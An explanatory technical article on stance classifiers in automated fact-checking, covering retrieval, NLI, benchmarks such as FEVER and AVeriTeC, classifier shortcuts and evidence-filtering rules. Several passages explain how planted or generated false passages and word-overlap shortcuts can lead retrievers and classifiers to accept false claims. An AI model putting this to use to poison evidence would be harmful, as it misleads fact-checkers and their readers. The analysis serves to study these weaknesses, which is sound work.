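# Stance Detection as an Evidence Filter in Fact-Checking, and Its Weakness against Generated Text

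## How automated fact-checking finds and weighs evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge a factual statement, called the claim, against written evidence. Journalists do the same work by hand, which can take several hours or days per claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). In most automated systems, a retriever first searches an evidence corpus, such as an encyclopedia, a set of scientific abstracts or the open web, for passages on the claim's subject. A verifier then reads those passages and returns a verdict, usually supported, refuted or not enough information.

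Some systems put a stance classifier between retrieval and verification. The classifier labels each passage as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither, and the system can use these labels to decide which passages reach the verifier.

### One claim through the pipeline

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that set the pattern for much of this field. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. One example in the annotation guidelines is "Schindler's List received no awards". In a separate round, annotators labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough information, and marked the sentences that justified each supported or refuted label.

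The first step is document retrieval. FEVER's baseline system compares the claim with Wikipedia pages using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight than common ones, and keeps the five closest pages. "Schindler's" is a rare word, so the film's page should rank near the top.

The baseline then selects passages by ranking the sentences on those five pages in the same way and keeping five of them. The relevant sentence is "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards (out of twelve nominations)". This shares almost no words with the claim except "awards", since it calls the film "it" and uses "recipient" instead of "received". A ranker that counts shared words could easily rank a sentence higher that repeats the film's title and mentions no prize. Thorne and colleagues give a harder case, in which a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim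 that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, although the claim does not mention Hawaii. Refuting evidence often depends on words that the claim lacks, whereas a passage that agrees with a claim can repeat it, so matching on words probably favours agreement somewhat.

These two steps often miss necessary evidence. For claims that Wikipedia could support or refute, the five pages contained complete evidence 55.30% of the time, and the five sentences did so 44.22% of the time.

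Suppose the system keeps the Academy Awards sentence. A stance classifier takes the claim and one passage at a time and returns a probability for each stance. It should label this sentence as opposing the claim, and a sentence about where the crew shot the film as neither supporting nor opposing it. Since one passage opposes the claim and none supports it, the system then returns the verdict "refuted".

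The FEVER baseline merges the last two steps. It joins the five sentences into one text and classifies that text against the claim. On the test set, it reached the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. When it also had to produce the right evidence, its score fell to 31.87%. In a sample of 961 errors, retrieval found no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases, while the classifier misjudged suitable evidence in 13.84%. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best of 23 teams in a public contest later that year raised the score for verdicts with the right evidence to 64.21%. Those scores are old, but systems still divide the work in much the same way.

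### Relevance, stance, truth and reliability

Four properties are easy to confuse when weighing evidence. Relevance, which the retriever measures, is how closely a passage matches the claim in topic and wording. Stance is whether the passage supports the claim, opposes it or does neither. Truth is whether the passage's content is correct. Source reliability is the publisher's track record. Relevance and stance depend on both the claim and the passage, and a model can estimate them from those two texts alone, whereas the passage's truth depends on facts outside them.

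| Passage, for the claim "Schindler's List received no awards" | Relevant? | Stance | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It won seven Academy Awards out of twelve nominations. | Yes | Opposes | Yes |
| The crew shot much of the film in Kraków. | Slightly | Neither | Yes |
| Schindler's List drew twelve Academy Award nominations and won none of them. (Made-up example) | Yes | Supports | No |

The made-up sentence names the film and the prize, so a good retriever ranks it high. A good stance classifier then labels it as supporting because it clearly agrees with the claim. Both components have worked correctly, even though the sentence is false.

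A source's track record helps in judging a claim, but only on average, because a careful newspaper sometimes prints an error and a blog with a poor record can copy a figure correctly.

### The stance of a passage and the verdict on a claim

Stance detection began as a broader task than fact-checkers need. In *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification*, Hardalov, Arora and colleagues (2021) adopt a general definition, in which the task is to decide whether a text's author is for or against some target. A social media reply that reads "yes indeed" therefore has a stance, although it offers no evidence. In FEVER, the task is narrower, to decide whether the content of a passage supports the claim. Hardalov and colleagues note this difference but still count FEVER as a stance task, because it resembles an earlier contest in labelling news articles by their stance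 towards a headline.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first text is a passage and the second is a claim, this is nearly the same as labelling the passage's stance on the claim. Every team that described its FEVER system used some form of NLI for the final step. Unlike an NLI test, which supplies both texts, fact-checking also requires finding the passage.

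Training on ordinary NLI data also transferred poorly to fact-checking, at least in 2018. Thorne and colleagues tested one type of model on FEVER claims paired with the correct evidence. When trained on FEVER, it classified 80.82% or 88.00% of the claims correctly, depending on how the team had created the training examples for "not enough information". When trained on the Stanford NLI dataset, it classified 38.54% correctly.

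Part of the difficulty is deciding how much a passage must establish to support or refute a claim. The FEVER guidelines label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence is a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. Even though the sentence seems to refute the claim, people can hold two citizenships.

A verdict, by contrast, applies to the claim and depends on all the passages together. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the most populous. The sentences support the claim only when combined, so a classifier that reads one passage at a time could correctly answer "neither" for both and leave the system without evidence for a verdict.

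Passages can also conflict. SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 scientific claims and 5,183 research abstracts, labels each pair of claim and abstract but not the overall truth of the claim. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, explain that an overall label would require a systematic review by a team of experts. When they ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract reporting that viral loads fell after treatment with lopinavir/ritonavir and another reporting that the drugs had failed. The labels for both abstracts can be correct without settling whether the drugs work, and counting abstracts would be a poor way to decide.

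Even so, many systems do something close to counting. In the 2018 contest one team took a majority vote over its passages, another fed the separate labels to a small neural network, and the winner joined everything into a single text. A more explicit rule came with AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, with evidence from the web and a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The baseline of Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, labels the stance of each piece of evidence and then applies a fixed rule:

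- If some evidence supports the claim and some refutes it, the verdict is "conflicting".
- If all the evidence that takes a side takes the same one, that side is the verdict.
- If nothing takes a side, the verdict is "not enough evidence".

The rule is easy to inspect, but one wrong label can change the verdict. Even with evidence chosen by human annotators, only about 10% of the system's "conflicting" verdicts were correct. Often the classifier had mislabelled a piece of background information as refuting a claim that all the other evidence supported.

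### Retrieval-augmented generation

Newer systems hand the weighing to a language model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a setup in which a language model answers from retrieved passages as well as from whatever it absorbed in training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it with BART, a text generator of 400 million parameters, and a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their retriever turns the claim $x$ and each chunk $z$ into lists of numbers and scores the chunk by how well the two lists line up. BART then reads the claim together with one chunk at a time, and the system averages over the top few chunks:

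$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $y$ is the verdict. The first factor is the chunk's relevance and the second is what BART concludes from that chunk.

This example uses invented numbers for two passages about Schindler's List, one false and one true. The false passage has a relevance weight of 0.6, and BART gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 when it reads that passage. The true passage has a weight of 0.4, and the probability is 0.05. The total for "supported" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the false claim passes. The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who published it. The only protection is that a passage may influence BART less if it conflicts with what BART learned in training.

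On FEVER's three-way task, this system scored 72.5%, compared with 64.0% for BART without passages and 76.8% for the best specialised pipeline of the time. BART could therefore classify many claims correctly using only what it learned in training, and the passages added 8.5 points. The gap is wider on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, where *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy without evidence and InFact, a system that gives the model retrieved web pages, at 72.4%.

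Current systems mostly drop the explicit average and put all the passages into one prompt, but the order of work has hardly changed. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes the steps for entrants to that year's contest, who had to use open language models: retrieve web documents, optionally write questions about them, then predict the verdict.

Giving the model good evidence does not guarantee a good verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several open models the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156, largely because the larger model abstained far more often. With only the unrelated passages, the systems still reached a decision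 on 7% to 14% of claims, possibly from memory.

The same team also tried a more structured procedure, in which models propose findings with quotations, another model audits each finding, and ordinary code derives the verdict. The code uses a rule close to the AVeriTeC baseline's. A claim is refuted if a finding contradicts it and none supports it, supported in the reverse case, and conflicting if there are findings on both sides and nothing in the evidence resolves the conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues call the result a certificate but note that it does not prove the verdict true. Even if the quotation is exact and the audit is sound, the quoted passage may be wrong.

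### The trusted corpus

All of this works if the evidence corpus is trustworthy, and most systems assume it is. Guo and colleagues make the assumption explicit by treating evidence as whatever the system can retrieve from the chosen source, and veracity as agreement with that evidence. This is why they prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Thorne and colleagues also avoided "true" and "false" in FEVER, because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. In their guidelines, they warned claim writers that some of the Wikipedia text might be inaccurate, and added, "It is not your job to fact check the information".

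Treating Wikipedia as correct is a sensible choice for a benchmark like FEVER. It gives every claim a definite answer and lets researchers study retrieval and inference without first deciding which sources to trust. It also means that a high FEVER score shows agreement with Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is a mostly reliable source of evidence, but not entirely. Thorne and colleagues found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, cite worse cases, including a nationalist slant in the Croatian edition that lasted at least ten years, and edits by a medical device company's employees to favour treatments using its product.

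Open web search weakens the assumption much further. Anyone can publish a page, and search engines rank pages without checking each statement on them. The claims most in need of checking also tend to be new. Du and colleagues point out that evidence on a new claim comes from reporting published around the same time, which may repeat the same mistake or be written to mislead. Even careful human annotation lets in some unreliable sources. In AVeriTeC, 85 answers, under 1% of the total, rely on sources from a list of known misinformation sites. Some of these uses are legitimate, because showing that a claim started on a disreputable site is a way to debunk it. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the list was incomplete.

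In *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus*, Baly, Mohtarami and colleagues (2018) measured how often ordinary web pages agree with false claims. They searched the web for each of 422 Arabic claims, mostly about the war in Syria and related events, and had people label the stance of 3,042 documents without regard to whether the claim was true.

| Claims | Documents that agree | Documents that disagree |
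|---|---|---|
| 203 true claims | 371 | 5 |
| 219 false claims | 103 | 82 |

For true claims, stance is an excellent guide. For false ones, the documents that took a side agreed with the claim more often than not. This count probably somewhat overstates the web's support for false claims, because Baly and colleagues removed results from the website that had debunked them. Their simple fact-checker, which added up the predicted stances of whole documents, was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for always giving the more common answer. A weak stance classifier explains some of this poor result, but even a perfect one would have reported 103 documents in favour of false claims.

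## How a stance classifier labels a passage

Most recent stance classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network used in chatbots. A fact-checking system can use a small transformer trained only for this task or prompt a general-purpose language model for the label.

### From two texts to three probabilities

To compare the claim "Schindler's List received no awards" with the passage "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards", the system joins them into one string, with a marker between them. The model splits the string into words and fragments of words, called tokens, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In a series of layers, a mechanism called attention then updates each token's numbers using those of the other tokens, so the numbers for "no awards" come to depend on "seven Academy Awards". If the model summarised each text separately, it could compare only the two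 summaries.

After the last layer, a single list of numbers, $h$, represents the pair. A classification layer turns it into one score per stance, $z = Wh + b$, where the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid c, d) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $d$ is the passage and $k$ is one of the stances. For example, with invented scores of 0 for "supports", 2 for "opposes" and 1 for "neither", the probabilities would be 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the classifier would label the passage "opposes".

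Training uses pairs that annotators have already labelled. For each pair, it computes a penalty of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the annotators' label, and adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. In the example, the penalty is about 0.4 if the annotators chose "opposes" and 2.4 if they chose "supports". The only label used in the penalty is the stance label, so training does not teach the model whether a passage is true.

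Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych tested this design on ten stance datasets in *Stance Detection Benchmark* (2020), using the transformer BERT with one classification layer on top. Because of hardware limits, they cut each input to 100 tokens (words or word fragments). In a trial on news articles, this lowered the score by less than two points compared with a limit of 300. The average loss is small, but the model cannot use anything after the cut, such as a denial in the last paragraph.

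A long passage can also contain both sentences that support a claim and sentences that refute it. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned yes-or-no search queries into about 11,000 claims and had annotators label both whole Wikipedia sections and the sentences inside them. Of the sections that refuted a claim overall, 23.1% contained supporting sentences as well as refuting ones. Accuracy was similar for a classifier that labelled whole sections (65.5%) and a system that first picked out sentences and then applied NLI (66.0%).

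### Prompting a language model

A general-purpose language model can label stance without training on stance data. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, gave several models a definition of each label. "Favor" meant support or approval, and "against" meant opposition, rejection or criticism. "Neutral" covered texts that were unrelated, purely informational or too ambiguous to classify. The model writes its label as text. It still applies a softmax, but over its whole vocabulary of tokens instead of three stances.

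In zero-shot stance detection, the prompt partly replaces the labelled examples that a trained classifier learns from, so small choices in the prompt can affect the labels. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a prompt that allowed only the answers "favor" and "against". A stance filter built on that prompt would have to assign a side even to passages that only give background information.

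Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on VAST, a test set of 3,006 English texts, each paired with a topic. GPT-5.6 chose the right label for 78.5% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 for 74.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024, reached 79.3% after training on VAST's own examples. Jev, a commercial model that only picks from a fixed list of options, reached 78.1% and labelled the whole set for 7 cents, compared with $3.90 for GPT-5.6. That difference could matter for a filter that must label every passage retrieved for every claim. The team switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

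A low probability is only a rough sign that a label is wrong. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) prompted three open language models on four stance datasets and compared the probabilities of wrong and right labels. A random wrong label had a lower probability than a random right one about 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. Reviewing the 20% of labels with the lowest probabilities would find only 37% of the errors. Their own method, in which a second language model grades the evidence for each stance without seeing the first model's answer, raised that share to 41%.

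### What classifiers learn from

Emergent, a project in which journalists tracked rumours, supplied one of the first stance datasets for fact-checking, with about 2,600 examples. The journalists summed up each news article in one sentence, and the classifier had to label that sentence's stance on a claim.

The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 contest with 50 teams, reused this material but gave the systems whole articles to compare with a headline. It had four labels, which Mohtarami, Baly and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Stance Detection Using End-to-End Memory Networks*, illustrate with the claim that the singer Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion:

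| Label | What the article says |
|---|---|
| Agree | Plant turned down £500 million to re-form the group. |
| Disagree | His publicist calls a report of the refusal "rubbish". |
| Discuss | Plant "reportedly" tore up the deal. |
| Unrelated | Virgin Galactic is about to launch a spacecraft. |

The word "reportedly" can be all that distinguishes "discuss" from "agree". The organisers made the unrelated pairs by matching articles at random with headlines on other topics. Of the 75,385 pairs, 72.8% are unrelated, 17.7% discuss, 7.4% agree and 2.0% disagree.

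FEVER's pairs of claims and Wikipedia sentences are closer to what a fact-checker needs, but the dataset has no passages for claims labelled "not enough information", so each team has to find its own. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, took them from the article that best matched the claim's wording. These passages are harder to classify than random text, and they should teach a model that a passage can be relevant without taking a side.

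Many developers first train on natural language inference (NLI), which has large datasets such as MultiNLI, with 392,702 training pairs. Schiller and colleagues gained 3.4 points on average across their ten stance datasets by starting from a version of BERT already trained on a collection of language tasks that includes NLI. When they also trained on all ten datasets together, the gain rose to 5.1 points, but the resulting models performed worse on deliberately altered inputs.

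Models trained only on NLI data also do better on FEVER than they did in 2018. Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on MultiNLI, and it reached 70% accuracy on FEVER. Training on FEVER and testing on MultiNLI gave only 38%. Adding MultiNLI to FEVER's own training examples helped little, raising accuracy on FEVER from 96.5% to 96.8%.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

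Mohtarami and colleagues report that a program that always answers "unrelated" is right on 72.2% of the Fake News Challenge's test pairs, though it never identifies an article that agrees or disagrees. The organisers anticipated this by using a weighted score. A system earned 0.25 points for correctly classifying a pair as related or unrelated, and another 0.75 for choosing the right label for a related pair. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1, and the "unrelated" program gets only 0.394.

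Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, found that this score had much the same flaw. A program could beat the winning entry's 0.820 by separating related from unrelated pairs perfectly, which is easy, and labelling every related article "discuss". Per 100 test pairs, it would earn about 18.1 points on the 72.2 unrelated ones, 6.9 for recognising that the other 27.8 are related, and 13.2 more because 17.6 of those do only discuss the claim. That makes 38.2 points out of a possible 45.9, or 0.833.

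Hanselowski and colleagues proposed macro-F1 instead. For each label $k$, the F1 score is

$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

where $TP_k$ counts correct uses of the label, $FP_k$ wrong uses and $FN_k$ the cases it missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, so "disagree" counts as much as "unrelated".

| System | Official score | Macro-F1 | F1 for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
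| Always "unrelated" | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Perfect separation, then always "discuss" | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Winning entry | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
| Second-placed entry | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| Best new model in the re-analysis | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.180 |
| Human annotators, combined | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

The winner almost never identified a disagreeing article correctly. This is the worst kind of error for a fact-checker, who needs opposing passages to expose a false claim.

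The task is hard partly because people disagree about the labels. When five people labelled 200 pairs, their agreement was 0.686 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it fell to 0.218 without the unrelated pairs. The 2017 systems still performed well below humans, and transformers later closed much of the gap. Hardalov and colleagues report that RoBERTa, an improved BERT, raised the best F1 for "disagree" from 0.18 to 0.58 and for "agree" from 0.50 to 0.70.

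### New topics, and support mistaken for opposition

Fact-checkers constantly meet claims on subjects absent from their classifier's training data. To simulate this, the Fake News Challenge reserved 100 of its 300 topics for the test. Hanselowski and colleagues found that macro-F1 was about 0.2 lower on those topics than in cross-validation on the training topics.

Performance fell further when a classifier was tested on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. The same team built a second dataset from readers' posts in New York Times debates. On these posts, their best network had a macro-F1 of 0.524 when trained on similar posts, but 0.401 when trained on the challenge's news articles. On the news articles, its macro-F1 fell from 0.609 to 0.373 when it was trained on the posts instead. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues found an even steeper fall in the related task of picking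 out evidence sentences, where a model trained on FEVER had an F1 of 75.4% on FEVER and 19.8% on claims based on real search queries.

Researchers still treat transfer to new topics as an open problem. One track of *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a contest on Arabic tweets, trains systems on other topics and then tests them on women driving.

The most recent comparison suggests that large language models handle new topics better than small trained classifiers do. Li and colleagues also tested models on a set of 2,584 Chinese conversations, where the task is to label the stance of the last message on a topic absent from the training data. Qwen2.5-7B, which had narrowly led on VAST, labeled 61.0% correctly, even after training on the set's other topics. Results varied widely among the prompted models, and the table also shows how often each confused support with opposition.

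| Prompted model | Accuracy | Support and opposition confused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 74.7% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 101 |
| Jev | 58.4% | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.3% | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 54.6% | 462 |

Labeling an opposing passage as supporting is the most harmful error, because it adds evidence to the wrong side, whereas labeling it neutral only loses one piece of evidence. GPT-5.6 made this error in 1.4% of the conversations and Qwen3.8-Flash in 17.9%, so the choice of language model matters a great deal. Conversations are unusually hard to classify, since a reply can oppose a topic by agreeing with someone who opposes it. But all five models also did worse when the topic was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase, and the topics in fact-checking are always claims.

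### Shortcuts

A classifier can also score well without properly comparing the claim and the passage. If a surface pattern usually occurs with a label in the training data, the model may learn the pattern instead. Anyone who plants a passage could exploit this shortcut, because they choose the wording.

One shortcut is to ignore the passage. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims with no evidence at all. It was right 61.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%, and came within about eight points of the best system from the 2018 contest. To find out how, they ranked two-word phrases $w$ by how strongly they went with a label $l$:

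$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The ranking favours phrases that are both common and closely tied to one label. The top phrases for "refuted" were mostly negations. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were refuted, probably because annotators who had to make a true sentence false often negated it.

The team then built a test set in which the label cannot be predicted from the claim alone. One original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence that says so. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both claim and sentence call him American. Swapping the sentences between the pairs gives two refuted cases, so each claim appears once with each label. The full set has 956 pairs, and a model that reads only the claim can label at most half of them correctly. On the newly written pairs, BERT's accuracy was 58.3%, compared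 with 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with the same two labels. The 2018 winner's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, but its drop looks somewhat larger because the researchers had started from pairs that it labelled correctly.

Changes to training helped only partly. Giving more weight to examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", raised BERT to 61.6% on the new pairs. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a stronger method, which uses a second model that receives only the claim and discounts what that model can predict. This method added 9.8 points on the balanced test.

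Classifiers also use the passage, so the bias is only partial. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

VitaminC, a dataset Schuster and colleagues published in 2021, directly tests whether a classifier responds to the passage. They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, such as one raising Germany's confirmed coronavirus cases from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there were more than 400 cases and the new one supports it, although the two sentences are nearly identical. Annotators wrote claims for about 107,000 such edits. They also rewrote sentences from FEVER to reverse their meaning, which brought the total to almost 489,000 claim-passage pairs.

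ALBERT trained only on FEVER changed its label in 56% of cases when the researchers swapped in a passage with the opposite meaning. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, and a larger ALBERT reached 91%. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER pairs fell by less than a percentage point. The larger ALBERT showed somewhat less of the earlier bias even when trained on FEVER alone, scoring 87% on the balanced test.

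This improvement has a security drawback, because a better stance classifier also follows a planted passage more faithfully. Many of the rewritten sentences in the dataset are fictional, and its labels still count following them as correct. Schuster and colleagues explicitly want a classifier to reject the true claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks if a made-up passage contradicts it, which is correct behaviour for a stance classifier.

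Shared words are another shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict "entailment" whenever the first text contains all the words of the second. In MultiNLI, this rule gives the right label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for only 261. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rule fails half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it.

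"Right for the Wrong Reasons" used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first, to test four models trained on MultiNLI. All four were almost always right when the first sentence entailed the second, but mostly scored below 10% when it did not, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online scored 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists scored 97%, with no similar lean towards "entailment". Used as a stance classifier, a model like these would tend to label a passage as supporting a claim because it repeats the claim's words, even if it reverses who did what.

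After 30,000 examples in the style of HANS were added to the training data, most models got nearly every test example right. But models could also learn a new shortcut from the added examples. When the researchers left passive sentences that do entail the second text out of the training data, BERT got all of them wrong in testing, probably because every passive sentence it had trained on did not entail the second text.

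Small trained classifiers still tend to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training on MultiNLI scores 84.6% on that dataset's own test and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. A specialised training method raises the second score to 54.3%, but results vary widely between runs. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs, though it is correct for only half of them. Classifiers can also learn this habit from new datasets. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset on Southeast Asian culture, a rule based only on word overlap predicted 56.95% of the labels correctly before filtering and 39.66% on the version filtered to be hard.

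Negation in the passage causes similar trouble. Hanselowski and colleagues found that the 2017 systems relied on words such as "false" and "hoax" to recognise disagreement, and missed denials in plainer language, such as a remark that a story "sounded outlandish" because it was outlandish.

Large language models handle negation better, but not reliably. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open models still often complete the sentence "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word "cannot" lowers the model's preference for that answer, but other attention components raise it again, and switching some of them off largely restores the correct preference. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) found that two language models' answers in NLI tests mostly fit a sensible rule, which depends on whether the texts describe the same event and whether negation puts them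 on opposite sides. Both findings can hold, because completing a sentence draws on what a model associates with flying, whereas NLI, which is closer to stance classification, supplies both texts.

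## How stance labels decide which passages are kept

A stance classifier returns three probabilities for each passage, and the system needs a rule for using them to choose evidence. Some rules discard passages, others only group or reorder them, and a few use stance during the search. Researchers designed these rules to handle irrelevant text, contradictory sources and ordinary misinformation. None of the experiments in this section included passages written to get past the rule.

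### Discarding passages that take no side

The simplest stance filter has four steps:

1. Retrieve passages for the claim.
2. Compute the probability of each stance for each passage.
3. Discard a passage if "neither" is its most probable stance.
4. Send the remaining passages to the verifier.

The filter is meant to protect the verifier from irrelevant text, which can mislead a language model even when the model can answer correctly without it. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in question answering and tested a similar filter in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. One of their questions was who plays Jason on the television series General Hospital. Llama-2-13B, an open language model, answered correctly without retrieved text but incorrectly when the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a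 character called Cooper.

In their version, the language model answers each question twice, first with the retrieved passage and then without it. A small NLI model checks whether the passage entails the combined question and answer. If the probability of entailment is at least 0.5, the system uses the first answer; otherwise it uses the second. For questions that take several steps, the retrieved text must also entail every intermediate answer.

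This filter is stricter than a fact-checker would want, because it rejects passages that contradict the claim along with neutral ones. A fact-checking version would keep passages that clearly oppose the claim.

The team tested the filter with the top search result and with passages retrieved for unrelated questions. The table gives Llama-2-13B's scores out of 100 on five sets of questions.

| Question set | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
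|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (one step) | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA (several steps) | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (several steps) | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

When the retrieved passages were random, the filter returned every score to its level without retrieval. It also removed the harm that top results caused on StrategyQA. But it discarded many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, good search results added 24 points, and the filter eliminated 16 of those points.

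The NLI model often gave low entailment scores to passages that helped. For 83% of the 2WikiMQA questions, it gave the top result less than a one-in-three chance of entailing the answer, yet retrieval raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues read 25 examples per dataset where the passage helped despite a low entailment score. In about half, the NLI model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was correct but the passage did not entail it directly, possibly because the language model had combined the passage with knowledge from its training. A fact-checker would face the same problem with claims that need two sentences of evidence, such as FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots.

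Training the language model to ignore bad passages worked better than filtering them out. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, with a mix of top, low-ranked and random passages. The model scored 45.7 with top results and 33.8 with random passages, close to the 34.1 of a model trained and tested without retrieval. Some of the gain over the filter comes from training on the task itself, since even the model trained without passages scored 42.8 with top results. Unlike fine-tuning, the filter works with a language model whose weights the developer cannot change.

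Low-ranked search results were a harder test, because they are often close to the topic. The filter did not help with them on Natural Questions, where the score was 30.2 without it and 29.8 with it. When a low-ranked passage led the model to a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages. The filter is poorly suited to catching such errors, because it compares the passage with an answer that the model may have copied from it. The team did not test passages written to supply a wrong answer.

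### Keeping the passages with the strongest stance

Discarding neutral passages can still leave too many for a verifier or a human reader. A system can instead rank passages by the probability of their stance and keep the top few. *Uni-DUE Student Team* (Kowollik and Aker, 2018) used a version of this rule in the 2018 FEVER contest.

Their search returned an average of 38.7 candidate sentences per claim, compared with the baseline's five. It also replaced words such as "it" with the title of the Wikipedia page, so that "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards" would name Schindler's List. An NLI model then gave each sentence a probability for each stance.

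Because there are so many candidates, the system scores each sentence to suppress irrelevant ones. Each sentence starts with 15 points, three each for verbs, nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. It loses a point for each word of those types that appears in the claim but not in the sentence, though no category can fall below zero. The Academy Awards sentence would lose a point for lacking "received" and keep about 14. The system multiplies the three probabilities by 0.3 for any sentence with 11 points or fewer.

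The verdict is then the stance with the highest single value across all the sentences:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \, \max_i \; w_i \, P(k \mid c, d_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is 0.3 for a penalised sentence and 1 for any other. The largest of three probabilities is at least one third, so a penalised sentence cannot outrank an unpenalised one. Finally, the system keeps the five sentences with the highest probability for the winning stance $\hat{k}$.

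The system reaches a verdict first and then selects evidence that fits it. Suppose one sentence supports a claim with probability 0.91 and four others each oppose it with probability 0.90. The verdict would be "supported", and the system would then rank all the sentences by how strongly they support the claim. A stance quota, which reserves places for each side, would keep some of the opposing sentences.

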